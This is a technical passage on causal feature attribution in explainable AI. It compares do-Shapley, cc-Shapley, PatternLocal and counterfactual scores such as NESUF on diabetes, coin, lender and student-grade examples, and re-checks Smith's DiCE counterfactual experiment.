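with the usual Shapley weights. (Martin and Haufe's appendix subtracts E[Y|do(X_j)] instead, apparently a misprint.) Jung and colleagues prove that this is the only measure that meets four conditions. The contributions add up to the effect of setting all the features, and a feature with no causal effect gets zero. Features with equal effects get equal contributions, and the contributions of any group of features approximate the effect of setting that group.

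Neither eating breakfast nor having high glucose causes diabetes in this graph, so both do-Shapley values are zero. These zeros are correct but don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is informative. Jung and colleagues require the target to come last in the causal order, so do-Shapley wasn't meant for this problem. They add that the target can also be a model's output, which comes last. In that case, do-Shapley values equal causal Shapley values, and breakfast gets 0.24 instead of 0.

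Intrinsic causal contribution, a measure by Janzing and co-authors, credits a variable only for variation it doesn't inherit from its causes. It is also zero for both features, because the random influences on breakfast and glucose have no effect on who has diabetes.

### cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe's own method observes the feature it scores but sets the others, which they call the context, by intervention. The importance of feature X_j in the context S is

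I(X_j; do(S)) = E[Y|X_j, do(S)] − E[Y|do(S)]

and the cc-Shapley value (for "causal context") is the average of this quantity over all contexts, with the usual Shapley weights.

Observing the feature matters because glucose is an effect of diabetes. A high reading is evidence of the disease, but raising someone's glucose would not cause it, so do-Shapley values miss this evidence. Intervening on the context also matters because it deletes the arrows into the context variables, so they can no longer act as colliders. When glucose is set by intervention, breakfast carries no information about diabetes and gets a score of zero. Glucose is exactly as informative whether breakfast is set by intervention or observed, because nothing in the graph affects breakfast.

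Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero whenever every path between it and the target is blocked. Scoring each feature on its own would also guarantee this, but it would lose useful information. A glucose reading of 130 alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to only 18%, so glucose would score just 0.03. Its cc-Shapley value of 0.37 also reflects how much more informative the reading is once the doctor knows that breakfast was small.

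Some features matter only in combination. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips that equal 1 or −1, and let the target be their product. Neither coin alone says anything about the target, but together they determine it. cc-Shapley values give credit to both. (Martin and Haufe use coins that equal 0 or 1, for which their claim that each coin alone is uninformative is false: if either coin is 0, so is the product.)

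These advantages have a price:

- The method needs the full causal graph, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.
- It doesn't scale. Each combination of a feature and a context requires two fitted models. Seven features have 448 such combinations, and 20 features have more than 10 million.
- The values don't add up to the prediction. For the patient with C = 40 they sum to 0.37, although the gap is 0.72.
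- Each variable must mean the same thing in every case, which rules out the pixels of ordinary photographs.

Martin and Haufe say that the method can explain a model's output instead of the target. Breakfast would then get 0.24, the same as its causal Shapley value, because C does affect the output when glucose is fixed at 130. The zero is therefore partly a result of explaining diabetes instead of the model's output.

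### Tests on simulated and real data

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and a target, in which any two variables had an 80% chance of a direct link. In each system, they measured how strongly one feature, X1, predicted the target alone, with an observed X2, and with X2 set by intervention. Where X2 acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed X1's coefficient substantially, while intervening on it barely changed the coefficient.

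The graphs in this test came from DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that learns a causal graph from data, so the correction can work without prior knowledge of the graph. The conditions were favourable, though, because the simulated systems had the linear equations and non-normal errors that the algorithm assumes. The test also covers only one context feature at a time, not complete cc-Shapley values.

In a second simulation, body mass does affect the target, diabetes, and body mass and diabetes both raise a patient's glucose and average blood sugar. Raising body mass from 25 to 35 increases the simulated risk of diabetes from 12% to 27%. Ordinary Shapley values nevertheless gave high body mass a negative value, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one.

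The equations show why the sign flipped. In an ideal model that uses body mass and average blood sugar, one more point of body mass near 25 raises the log-odds of diabetes by 0.1 through its real effect. But it also lowers them by about 5, because heavier people have higher blood sugar even without diabetes, so the same blood sugar is weaker evidence of the disease. Body mass is both a cause of diabetes and, in Martin and Haufe's broader sense, a suppressor.

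Counterfactual scores also get the direction right. If body mass rose from 25 to 35 and everything else responded, some people would develop diabetes, which would raise their blood sugar. This ideal model detects almost every case, so the NESUF would be about 0.15, the same as the increase in risk.

Martin and Haufe ran a test on real protein measurements from Sachs and colleagues, with levels sorted into three categories. They tried to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. Higher levels of PKC, one of the seven, went with slightly higher levels of PKA. Ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, whereas cc-Shapley values reflected the slight positive relationship.

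This agrees with the theory, since several colliders lie between PKC and PKA in the published graph. It is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct importance of each protein. The researchers also fitted a causal model to the measurements and calculated both kinds of values on samples from that model, so the comparison assumes the graph is correct.

### Computing values from many interventions

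Any method that averages over contexts soon needs a large number of calculations, but the causal graph can reduce that number. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A has no effect on Y once B is set, so one calculation covers both {A, B} and {B}. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* presents an algorithm that finds such redundant features and stores each result for reuse. In random graphs where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of existing, it avoided about 90% of the calculations as the number of features grew. With 100 features and an approximate method, it reduced the running time only from 26 minutes to 21.

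*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact method that groups all the sets of features that have the same effect and evaluates each group once. Its running time is proportional to the number of groups. Twenty features in a chain form 21 groups, counting the empty set, while 20 features that affect the target only directly form more than a million. In graphs learned from 156 real data sets, the number of groups was often far below the maximum.

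Before calculating do-Shapley values, an analyst has to check that the data and the graph determine the effect of every intervention. Hidden common causes can leave some effects undetermined. Witter and colleagues also prove that checking each feature on its own is enough. Their experiments treat the learned graphs as true, so they test the speed and accuracy of the calculation, not whether the values describe real causes.

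These shortcuts don't help explain a model that uses every feature as an input, because each feature has its own arrow into the prediction and so no set is redundant. Martin and Haufe suggest that similar approximations might make cc-Shapley values practical, but they haven't tried them.

### Must a feature unrelated to the target score zero?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should give importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most of the purposes for which people want explanations. If a method breaks this rule by giving importance to breakfast, a doctor may reject a good model because it relies on breakfast, a researcher may announce that carbohydrates protect against diabetes, and a patient may start eating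 more of them.

The argument rests on earlier mathematical results. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) studied a problem with two features. The first contains the target plus noise, and the second, the suppressor, contains only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The ideal linear model gives the suppressor a weight equal to −c × s1/s2 times the first feature's weight, where c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the first and second features. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the first feature's, and in other cases it can be more than twice as large.

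Wilming and colleagues then derived formulas for the scores that popular methods would give. The suppressor gets a nonzero score from the model's gradient, permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME, integrated gradients, and both marginal and conditional SHAP. It also gets one from counterfactual explanations that search for the smallest input change that would reverse a decision.

In the diabetes example, such an explanation for the patient with C = 40 could be that the model would have given a negative decision at C = 52. This is true if only the recorded value of C changes. But if the patient had actually eaten 12 more, glucose would have risen by nearly 5 and the decision would have stayed positive.

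A few methods give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output across the data. The ideal model removes the noise that the suppressor measures, so its output doesn't vary with the suppressor and the covariance is zero. The other successful methods also use the relationships between the features in the data, while many of the unsuccessful ones use only the model.

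### Extending the remedy to nonlinear models

Pattern applies to linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to non-linear models with PatternLocal. Like LIME, this method first approximates the model near one case with a linear model. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output among similar cases in the training data. It relies on this output instead of the true target because using the target would explain the task rather than the model.

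Their small example has two hidden signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the target is positive when s1 and s2 have the same sign. The feature x3 is a suppressor. The best classifier uses it to recover the signals, since (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) = s1 × s2. LIME and similar methods gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

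Gjølbye and colleagues also give a proof that the score for x3 is exactly zero. The proof uses covariances from the whole population, but the method gives more weight to nearby cases. If these weights follow a bell curve with a width of h standard deviations of the signals, the correction cancels only a share h²/(1 + h²) of the suppressor's own contribution. That share is half for h = 1 and 90% for h = 3. A narrower neighbourhood therefore makes the explanation more local but leaves more of the suppressor's contribution in the score.

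On artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods in most of the nonlinear tests. When shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. The researchers tuned every method by comparing its output with the correct answers on separate images. A user with real data has no such answers, so PatternLocal may do less well in practice.

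Haufe and colleagues also cite PatternGAM, a related method that Clark and colleagues proposed in 2025 for models that add up a separate curve for each feature.

### The case for a nonzero score

The diabetes model does use C. The ideal model misclassifies 1.5% of patients when it uses both features and 5.0% when it uses glucose alone, so a developer who dropped breakfast because of its zero score would more than triple the number of errors. The model is also sensitive to mistakes in the record. If a patient ate a small breakfast but reported a large one, the predicted probability of diabetes could fall from 87% to 1%. A hospital needs to know about this sensitivity when deciding how carefully to ask about breakfast, and it can't learn about it from the zero score.

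Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, acknowledge that "important" can mean either that a feature influences the model's decision or that it is statistically related to the target. They choose the second meaning because people tend to read explanations that way. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods are designed to find the features a model uses, and that a developer may want this information to remove unnecessary inputs. The dispute is therefore more about how readers will understand the word "important" than about what the model does.

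Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In one of their examples, x1 = Y − x2, and the ideal model adds x1 and x2 to recover Y exactly. They say that intervening on x2 would not change the output. This is correct if x1 changes in response, as glucose responds to breakfast, but not if someone changes only the recorded value of x2.

The requirement also works poorly for features that matter only in combination. In the coin example, each coin is independent of the target, so a strict reading would give both coins a score of zero even though together they determine the target completely. The same is true of x1 and x2 in the PatternLocal example. PatternLocal gives them credit, which is sensible but violates the requirement as Haufe and colleagues define it. Martin and Haufe avoid the conflict by requiring a score of zero only when the graph contains no open path from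 the feature to the target.

At the other extreme, a method can meet the requirement by giving every feature a score of zero, as do-Shapley values do in the diabetes example. Haufe and colleagues present the requirement as necessary but not sufficient, so they would not count this as success.

The requirement can also fail for a model that corrects for a suppressor imperfectly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women, with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. An ideal model uses sex to remove this difference, so a nonzero weight on sex makes its predictions less dependent on sex. An auditor would therefore be wrong to take the weight as a sign of discrimination.

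A trained model might subtract too little or too much of breakfast's effect on glucose. Suppose it subtracts only 0.3 for each unit of C instead of 0.4. Eating 40 more units would raise glucose by 16, but the model would subtract only 12, so its predicted odds of diabetes would be about five times as high. Breakfast would then affect who gets a positive decision even though it is unrelated to diabetes, and a counterfactual score above zero would be correct.

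## Features independent of the outcome: when a score of zero is right

As the breakfast example showed, a feature's independence from the target doesn't determine its counterfactual score. Independence from the prediction doesn't determine it either, because a feature can be associated with the prediction, have a causal effect on it, both, or neither.

| | A causal path leads to the prediction | No causal path leads to the prediction |
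|---|---|---|
| Associated with the prediction | Season and the bike firm's forecast | Temperature and the hotel's forecast |
| Not associated with the prediction | One of two coins, if the model reports whether they differ | A coin that the model ignores |

Both features in the right-hand column score zero. The coin in the lower left is a harder case because it affects the prediction but looks irrelevant in the data.

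### Why a feature without a path scores zero

The proof by Galhotra and colleagues that a feature with no causal path to the prediction scores zero needs little more than the definition of an intervention:

1. A person's background factors and the structural equations together determine all of that person's features and the model's decision.
2. Setting X to a new value can change only the variables that X affects, directly or through other variables.
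3. The prediction is not one of them, so O(x), O(x') and the actual decision are the same for every person.
4. NEC, SUF and NESUF can be above 0 only if somebody's decision differs between x and x'. Nobody's does, so all three are 0.

The argument applies to each person separately, so it holds in every context k, with or without monotonicity or confounding. The printed proof mistakenly begins by assuming that O does not affect X, when it should assume that X does not affect O. Because a prediction never affects a feature, the proof as written would imply that every feature scores zero.

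The converse would be that a score of zero rules out a causal path. Galhotra and colleagues write that NESUF is non-zero if and only if the feature causally influences the decisions, but they prove less than this. They show that NESUF is above zero if raising the feature increases the share of positive decisions. A feature can have a path to the prediction and still leave that share unchanged. The reason is visible in an identity that always holds:

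P(o|do(x)) − P(o|do(x')) = NESUF(x, x') − NESUF(x', x)

NESUF(x', x) is the share of people for whom raising the feature turns a positive decision negative. Under monotonicity, this share is zero. Without monotonicity, the difference on the left can be zero either because the feature changes nobody's decision or because it helps and harms equal numbers of people.

### Two coins and an exclusive-or

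Let X and Z be independent fair coins that equal 0 or 1, and let the model give a positive decision when they differ (the exclusive-or function). As with the two coins in the cc-Shapley example, knowing one coin's value doesn't help predict the decision, but changing either coin's value always changes it.

| X | Z | Decision | Decision if X were 1 | Decision if X were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Negative | Positive | Negative |
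| 0 | 1 | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 1 | 0 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 1 | 1 | Negative | Negative | Positive |

Each row covers a quarter of cases. The decision is positive in half of the cases with X = 1 and half of the cases with X = 0, so X and the decision are independent. Nothing confounds X, and the monotone formula gives NESUF = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. NEC and SUF also come out as 0.

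The table shows the true scores. In the two rows with Z = 0, the decision is positive if X is 1 and negative if X is 0, so NESUF is 0.5. Every case with X = 1 and a positive decision has Z = 0 and would become negative with X = 0, so NEC is 1. SUF is also 1, for the same reason. Without monotonicity, the bounds are 0 to 0.5 for NESUF and 0 to 1 for NEC and SUF. The monotone formula therefore gives the lower bound for each score when the true value is the upper bound. Tian and Pearl prove that when nothing confounds a feature, the monotone estimates are still valid lower bounds if monotonicity fails.

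Monotonicity implies that P(o|do(x)) ≥ P(o) ≥ P(o|do(x')). All three probabilities are 0.5 here, so the coins pass this test even though monotonicity is false. LEWIS can order a feature's values by comparing the model's outputs, but the average output is the same for both values of a coin, and neither order would make the model monotone.

Adjusting for Z doesn't help either, because the formula averages an effect of +1 at Z = 0 and an effect of −1 at Z = 1. With Z = 0 as the context instead, the formula correctly gives a NESUF of 1. With Z = 1, it gives −1, which is impossible for a probability and shows that monotonicity has failed. Software that changes negative scores to 0 would hide this failure.

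An earlier paper also called *Probabilities of Causation* (Pearl, 1999) describes the same structure as a bet on a fair coin, in which the player's call decides every win and loss. Suppose instead that the bookie ignores the call and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. The player still wins half the time with either call, but all three scores for the call are 0. The two games look identical even in a controlled experiment, just as a treatment that does nothing looks identical to one that kills as many patients as it saves. Someone who also sees how the coin landed can tell the games apart. An auditor who sees only one feature and the decisions is in the same position as a player who sees only the call and the result, while the model's owner can see every input.

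The monotone estimate is exactly zero only when the coin is fair, but it is still wrong when the coin is slightly biased. If Z is 0 in 60% of cases, the true NESUF of X is 0.6, while the monotone estimate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Exclusive-or also causes problems for algorithms that learn causal graphs from data. Many of them assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing or blocked path in the graph. Such an algorithm removes both arrows because each coin, taken alone, is independent of the outcome. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) proposes also testing each variable against pairs of others. This detects the coins even if random noise sometimes reverses the outcome, but it doesn't show which of the three variables is the effect, since each coin is also the exclusive-or of the other coin and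 the outcome. When the outcome is a model's prediction, it can only be the effect, so this ambiguity disappears.

### Paths that cancel

A feature can also look irrelevant because it has two effects that cancel out. Marx and colleagues recount an example from Hesslow (1976), in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. In a linear version, let X be the dose, Z a second feature that the dose reduces, and U everything else that affects Z:

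Z = −0.5X + U

risk score = 0.2X + 0.4Z = 0.2X + 0.4(−0.5X + U) = 0.4U

Each unit of X adds 0.2 directly and takes away 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through Z. According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), effects cancel this way whenever the direct effect is minus the product of the effects along the indirect path. X is then independent of the score, as long as X is independent of U.

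If a model decides by comparing this score with a threshold, all three counterfactual scores for X are truly 0. The effects cancel for each person, so an intervention on X changes nobody's decision. Breakfast in the ideal diabetes model was an example.

A score of zero can be wrong when a feature's effects cancel on average. Suppose a model flags a woman if she is pregnant, or if she takes the pill and carries a clotting gene. One woman in ten would be pregnant without the pill, none would be with it, and one in ten carries the gene. These two traits are independent of each other and of who takes the pill. The model then flags 10% of women with the pill and 10% without it, so the monotone formula gives the pill a NESUF of 0. But the pill causes a flag for every carrier who would not otherwise be pregnant, or 9% of women (0.1 × 0.9), and prevents a flag for another 9%. NEC is 0.9, because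 nine in ten of the flagged pill users would not have been flagged without the pill.

Marx and colleagues cite a proof that exact cancellation almost never happens in linear systems with normally distributed errors, or in discrete systems, if no variables are hidden and the strengths of the effects are random. Near-cancellation is still a problem with a finite sample. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) points out that the sum of a direct and an indirect effect can be different from zero but arbitrarily close to it, whatever the sample size. With 5,000 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.03 before a standard test can distinguish it from zero. Some researchers therefore assume strong faithfulness, which *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) defines as a correlation above a chosen threshold between all variables that an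 open path connects. This makes the independence tests more reliable, but it assumes that near-cancellation doesn't occur.

Not every system arrives at its effects at random. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) describes control systems, which adjust an output to keep a measurement close to a reference value, as a thermostat does. In one of its examples, the output depends directly only on the current error, yet the output has zero correlation with the error and a correlation of 0.7 with the reference value. Training a model can also produce cancellation, as in the breakfast example, when cancellation makes the predictions more accurate.

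With only three variables, we can't tell from the data that two paths cancel. The pill and thrombosis are independent, but they become associated among women with the same pregnancy status. Breakfast and diabetes follow the same pattern, with glucose as the collider. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore return a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy. Marx and colleagues note that cancellation may be detectable when a path contains more variables.

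### A feature that only the model uses

A feature can also affect the prediction but not the target because the model has learned an accident of its training data.

A hypothetical lender knows whether each applicant has savings and whether the application number is odd. Half of all applicants have savings. Of these, 70% repay, compared with 30% of the rest, and these rates are the same for odd and even application numbers. The lender's model is a lookup table that approves an applicant if most training applicants with the same combination of the two features repaid.

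With 20 training applicants, five for each combination, the majority has a 16% chance of being misleading for any one combination. The trained model has a 47% chance of treating odd and even numbers differently, which falls to 7% with 100 training applicants.

Suppose that three of the five training applicants with an odd number and no savings happened to repay. The model now approves everybody with savings and everybody with an odd number. The effects of the application number are:

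| Score for an odd number | On repayment (target) | On approval (prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0 | 0.5 |
| SUF | 0 | 1 |
| NESUF | 0 | 0.5 |

Both columns are correct. An auditor needs the scores for approval because they show that the model's decisions on half of all applications depend on a meaningless number. An auditor who gave a score of 0 to every feature independent of the target, as Takahashi and colleagues do, would miss this fault.

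Some common importance measures would miss it too. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. The faulty model is right about 60% of new applicants, compared with 70% for a model that uses only savings. Shuffling the new applicants' application numbers leaves accuracy at 60%, because those numbers have no connection with repayment. The importance is zero even though the model relies on the number. Shuffling would reduce accuracy in the training data, which still contains the chance link between number and repayment that the model learned.

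A model that is too simple can give a score of zero to features that determine the target. If the target is the exclusive-or of two coins and the model can only add a separate weight for each, its best fit gives both a weight of zero. The coins then have no effect on the prediction, although together they determine the target. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) warns that a zero can result from a poor fit, or from a measure of error that doesn't capture the relevant dependence. For example, a feature might affect how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

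A non-zero importance is no easier to interpret. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives an example where a feature independent of the target has a permutation importance of 2. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, adds that importance does not imply a causal effect on the target. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes functional, conditional and risk-based kinds of zero importance and uses exclusive-or as one of its test cases. In the lender's case, the model's function depends on the application number, but the number gives no further information about repayment once savings are known.

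### A causal link of zero strength

Shapley values for individual cases are nonzero for both coins, whereas the monotone formula averages out over them. For a case with a positive decision, v(∅) is 0.5 and v(N) is 1. Learning either coin alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the coin added second gets the whole 0.5 increase. Averaging over both orders gives each coin ¼. For a negative decision, each gets −¼.

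Heskes and colleagues use this model to show a weakness of asymmetric Shapley values. If an analyst adds an arrow from X to Z with a strength of zero, the coins stay independent and the model stays the same, but asymmetric values now allow only the order in which X comes first. The values for a positive decision change from ¼ for each coin to 0 for X and ½ for Z. If the arrow pointed the other way, X would get ½ and Z would get 0. No data on the coins could be used to tell which graph is right, because the coins are independent in all of them.

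To see what happens near zero, Heskes and colleagues let the coins agree with probability (1 + ε)/2, so that ε measures the strength of the link. For the case in which both coins are 0, the arrow from X to Z gives these values:

| Strength of the link (ε) | Causal: X | Causal: Z | Asymmetric: X | Asymmetric: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.02 | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.49 |
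| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No arrow | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

As the link weakens, causal values smoothly approach the values they would have if the graph had no arrow, but asymmetric values jump. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in 100 runs with neural networks trained on 100 cases each.

The asymmetric value of zero for X is correct in the sense that X alone gives no information about the outcome. X still matters, though, because changing it reverses every decision. NEC, SUF and NESUF don't change when the analyst adds the arrow, because an arrow of zero strength doesn't alter the inputs that result from each intervention.

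Other Shapley values can also give misleading zeros. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. The paper constructs classifiers in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not, and others in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

### Checking a zero

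Anyone who can run the model can distinguish most of these cases by first changing only the feature's entry, then also updating the inputs it affects. Calculating those updates requires a causal graph and usually estimates of how strong the effects are.

| Feature | Associated with the decision? | Does editing the entry change decisions? | Do decisions change when other inputs respond? | True NESUF |
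|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that the model ignores | No | No | No | 0 |
| Temperature at the hotel | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Season at the bike firm | Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Breakfast, ideal model | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| One of two coins, exclusive-or | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| The pill and the clotting gene | No | Yes | Yes | 0.09 |
| Odd application number | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

Changing a feature's value while holding the other inputs fixed tests whether the Dummy axiom applies to it. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. An analyst can check every combination of inputs if the model has only a few yes-or-no inputs, but has to sample for larger models. If editing a feature changes 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at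 least one whose decision changes.

The analyst should count changes in each direction separately, because they can cancel out in an average. For the coins, editing X from 0 to 1 turns half of all decisions positive and half negative. Changes in both directions also show that monotonicity is false, so the analyst should replace the point estimates with bounds or calculate the scores case by case.

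Without access to the model, the analyst can test features in pairs, as Marx and colleagues suggest. Twenty features make 190 pairs. The test would still miss a model that checks whether an odd number of three coins landed heads, since any two of those coins are independent of the result.

These checks cannot show whether a model should have used a feature, because the odd application number produces the same results as a genuine cause of repayment would. Retraining the model on new applicants helps to distinguish the two. With 20 training applicants, a new model has only a 14% chance of again favouring odd numbers among people without savings, whereas a real effect would usually reappear.

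## Student grades: suggested changes checked against three known graphs

Many explanation tools suggest a change instead of giving a score. A student predicted to fail might learn that a higher grade in one subject would have changed the model's prediction to a pass. But raising that grade could change the prediction without changing the student's actual result. Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, simulated students from known equations and used those equations to calculate what each suggestion would do. For 10 of 30 suggestions, the calculated result differed from the model's prediction.

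### The tool and the simulated students

The suggestions came from DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a Python package. It searches for several altered versions of a case that together minimise

average prediction loss + λ1 × average distance from the original − λ2 × diversity

The loss is small when the model gives the altered cases the desired class. The second term keeps the changes small, the third makes the suggestions differ from one another, and λ1 and λ2 set their weights. The formula contains the model but no causal graph, and nothing in it requires the altered values to make sense together. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) checked DiCE's output on four data sets against rules about which values can occur together, and 56% to 100% of the suggestions broke the rules.

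Smith's student dataset has seven features: four grades (x1, x3, x6 and x7), age (x2), gender (x4) and whether the student has a bursary (x5). The target is a numerical result, y, and a result at or above the average counts as a pass here. A logistic regression predicts pass or fail from all seven features. Smith treats every feature as changeable, so one suggested change lowers a student's age by nearly two years.

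The three graphs differ only in the links between x3, x7 and the target. For each graph, Smith took five students and two suggestions per student.

| Graph | Arrows | Equation for the link | Pass mark | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | x7 → x3 → y | x3 = 0.4x7 + u3 | 79.07 | 3 of 10 |
| Fork | x3 → x7, x3 → y | x7 = 0.4x3 + u7 | 93.6 | 2 of 10 |
| Collider (a feature, x3) | x7 → x3, y → x3 | x3 = 0.4x7 + 0.6y + u3 | 66.84 | 5 of 10 |

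These are the equations that fit Smith's data. The printed ones have coefficients of 0.6 for the chain and 0.7 for the fork, and the printed collider equation leaves out y, so x3 would not be a collider.

### One student in three steps

One student in the collider graph has x1 = 46.8, x2 = 19.7, x3 = 58.9, x4 = 0, x5 = 1, x6 = 68.9 and x7 = 51.9. The student's result is 64.0, a fail. DiCE suggests raising x3 to 69.7, which would make the model predict a pass. Pearl's method for calculating what would have happened to an individual has three steps.

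1. Abduction: infer the student's noise terms, which stand for everything the features leave out. The equation for the result is y = 0.4 + 0.6x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.7x4 + 0.4x5 + 0.4x6 + u_y. Without the noise it gives 64.3, so u_y is about −0.3. The equation for x3 gives 0.4 × 51.9 + 0.6 × 64.0 = 59.2, so u3 is also about −0.3.
2. Action: replace the equation for x3 with x3 = 69.7 and leave the others alone.
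3. Prediction: recompute the result with the same noise terms. x3 doesn't appear in the equation for y, so the result is still 64.0 and the student still fails.

The model learned that students with a high x3 tend to pass. This is true, but only because a good result raises x3. Raising x3 in some other way doesn't change the result.

### The ten disagreements

| Graph | Suggested change | Model predicts | y before | y after |
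|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | x6 from 77.0 to 69.2, x7 from 51.4 to 53.4 | Fail | 81.7 | 79.1 |
| Chain | x3 from 23.2 to 19.0 | Fail | 82.3 | 79.8 |
| Chain | x3 from 25.6 to 21.7 | Fail | 83.7 | 80.9 |
| Fork | x1 from 52.3 to 53.5, x2 from 18.7 to 22.1 | Fail | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Fork | x1 from 54.4 to 46.1 | Fail | 100.7 | 95.7 |
| Collider | x2 from 21.1 to 20.7, x3 from 57.4 to 69.5 | Pass | 62.3 | 62.1 |
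| Collider | x3 from 58.9 to 69.7 | Pass | 64.0 | 64.05 |
| Collider | x1 from 43.3 to 46.9, x3 from 56.7 to 63.1 | Pass | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| Collider | x3 from 63.9 to 54.8 | Fail | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Collider | x3 from 63.9 to 61.5, x5 from 1 to 0 | Fail | 67.4 | 67.4 |

All five disagreements that Smith counts for the collider graph involve x3, which cannot alter the result. Two more suggestions should also count as disagreements. For one student, DiCE proposed lowering only x7, from 59.7 to either 47.2 or 48.6. Smith reports that y rises from 64.1 to 73.1 in both cases and counts them as agreements. But x7 has no effect on y in this graph, so y must stay at 64.1, which is a fail. This brings the total to 7 disagreements out of 10. The other three suggestions change only features that affect the result, and all three work.

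The fork results provide very little evidence about forks. In this graph, x7 is misleading because it is associated with the result without affecting it, but none of the ten suggestions changes x7. Both disagreements involve only x1 and x2, which affect the result directly and have no links with other features, so a model that did not use the graph could still have predicted their effects correctly.

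Mislabelled students may be part of the explanation. The table lists a student with 94.1 as a fail and students with 92.6 and 92.9 as passes, which no single pass mark can produce. In the first fork disagreement, which involves the student with 92.9, DiCE was supposed to turn a pass into a fail. Instead, it raised two features that both improve the result, and y moved from below the pass mark to above it. If the label was reversed, the suggestion correctly turned a fail into a pass.

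*CAFE* (2026) presents a method for predicting individual counterfactual outcomes and includes the test missing here. On simulated forks, where changing the feature should not change anyone's outcome, the method's typical error was about 0.01.

### One noise term in two equations

The disagreements in the chain have a different source. Smith lists the same noise value for x3 and y for each of the five students in this graph. The match also appears in the data, so it is not just an error in the table. In the first row of the chain data, x3 − 0.4x7 is −0.53374, and so is the part of y that the features leave unexplained. The two values agree to five decimal places in all five rows that Smith prints, so the simulation must have used the same random number in both equations. This shared noise is effectively a hidden common cause of x3 and y.

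A model with access to both x3 and x7 can work out this number, since it equals x3 − 0.4x7. Adding it to the true equation gives

y = 0.4 + 0.6x1 + 0.4x2 + 1.6x3 + 0.7x4 + 0.4x5 + 0.4x6 − 0.4x7

This predicts every student's result perfectly but gives x3 a weight of 1.6, when its true effect is 0.6. Lowering x3 from 23.2 to 19.0 would cut the predicted result by 6.7 points, to a clear fail, but the actual result would fall by only 2.5 points and stay above the pass mark. The third chain disagreement arises in the same way. With separate noise terms, a good model would have learned the correct weight for x3, and neither disagreement should have occurred.

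The first chain disagreement does depend on the chain. Raising x7 by 2 points raises x3 by 0.8 and the result by about 0.5. The student would have failed with 78.6 without this increase, but Smith calculates a result of 79.08 with it, a pass by 0.01.

Near misses like this are expected because DiCE searches for small changes, so its suggestions tend to land just past the model's decision boundary. All five disagreements for the chain and fork graphs are within 2.1 points of the pass mark, where a small model error can produce the wrong class.

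Smith, who worked out all thirty cases by hand, calls the results inconclusive and recommends a simulation with 500 to 1,000 suggestions. If every graph had the same rate of disagreement, a gap as wide as the one between 2 and 5 out of 10 would still appear about 46% of the time, so the thirty cases are best read as an illustration.

### A new prediction or a new result

Smith compares the model's prediction with the student's actual result, but DiCE only promises to change the prediction. For the student in the worked example, it would keep that promise. The collider data also share a noise term, and the formula that recovers y from the features is

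y = (x3 − 0.4x7 + a) / 1.6

where a is the result without its noise term, 64.3 for this student. Raising x3 to 69.7 moves the predicted result to 70.8, and nothing else responds in a way that would bring it back down. The student would get a predicted pass and an actual fail. Research on recourse, meaning advice on how to reverse a decision, calls this gaming. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

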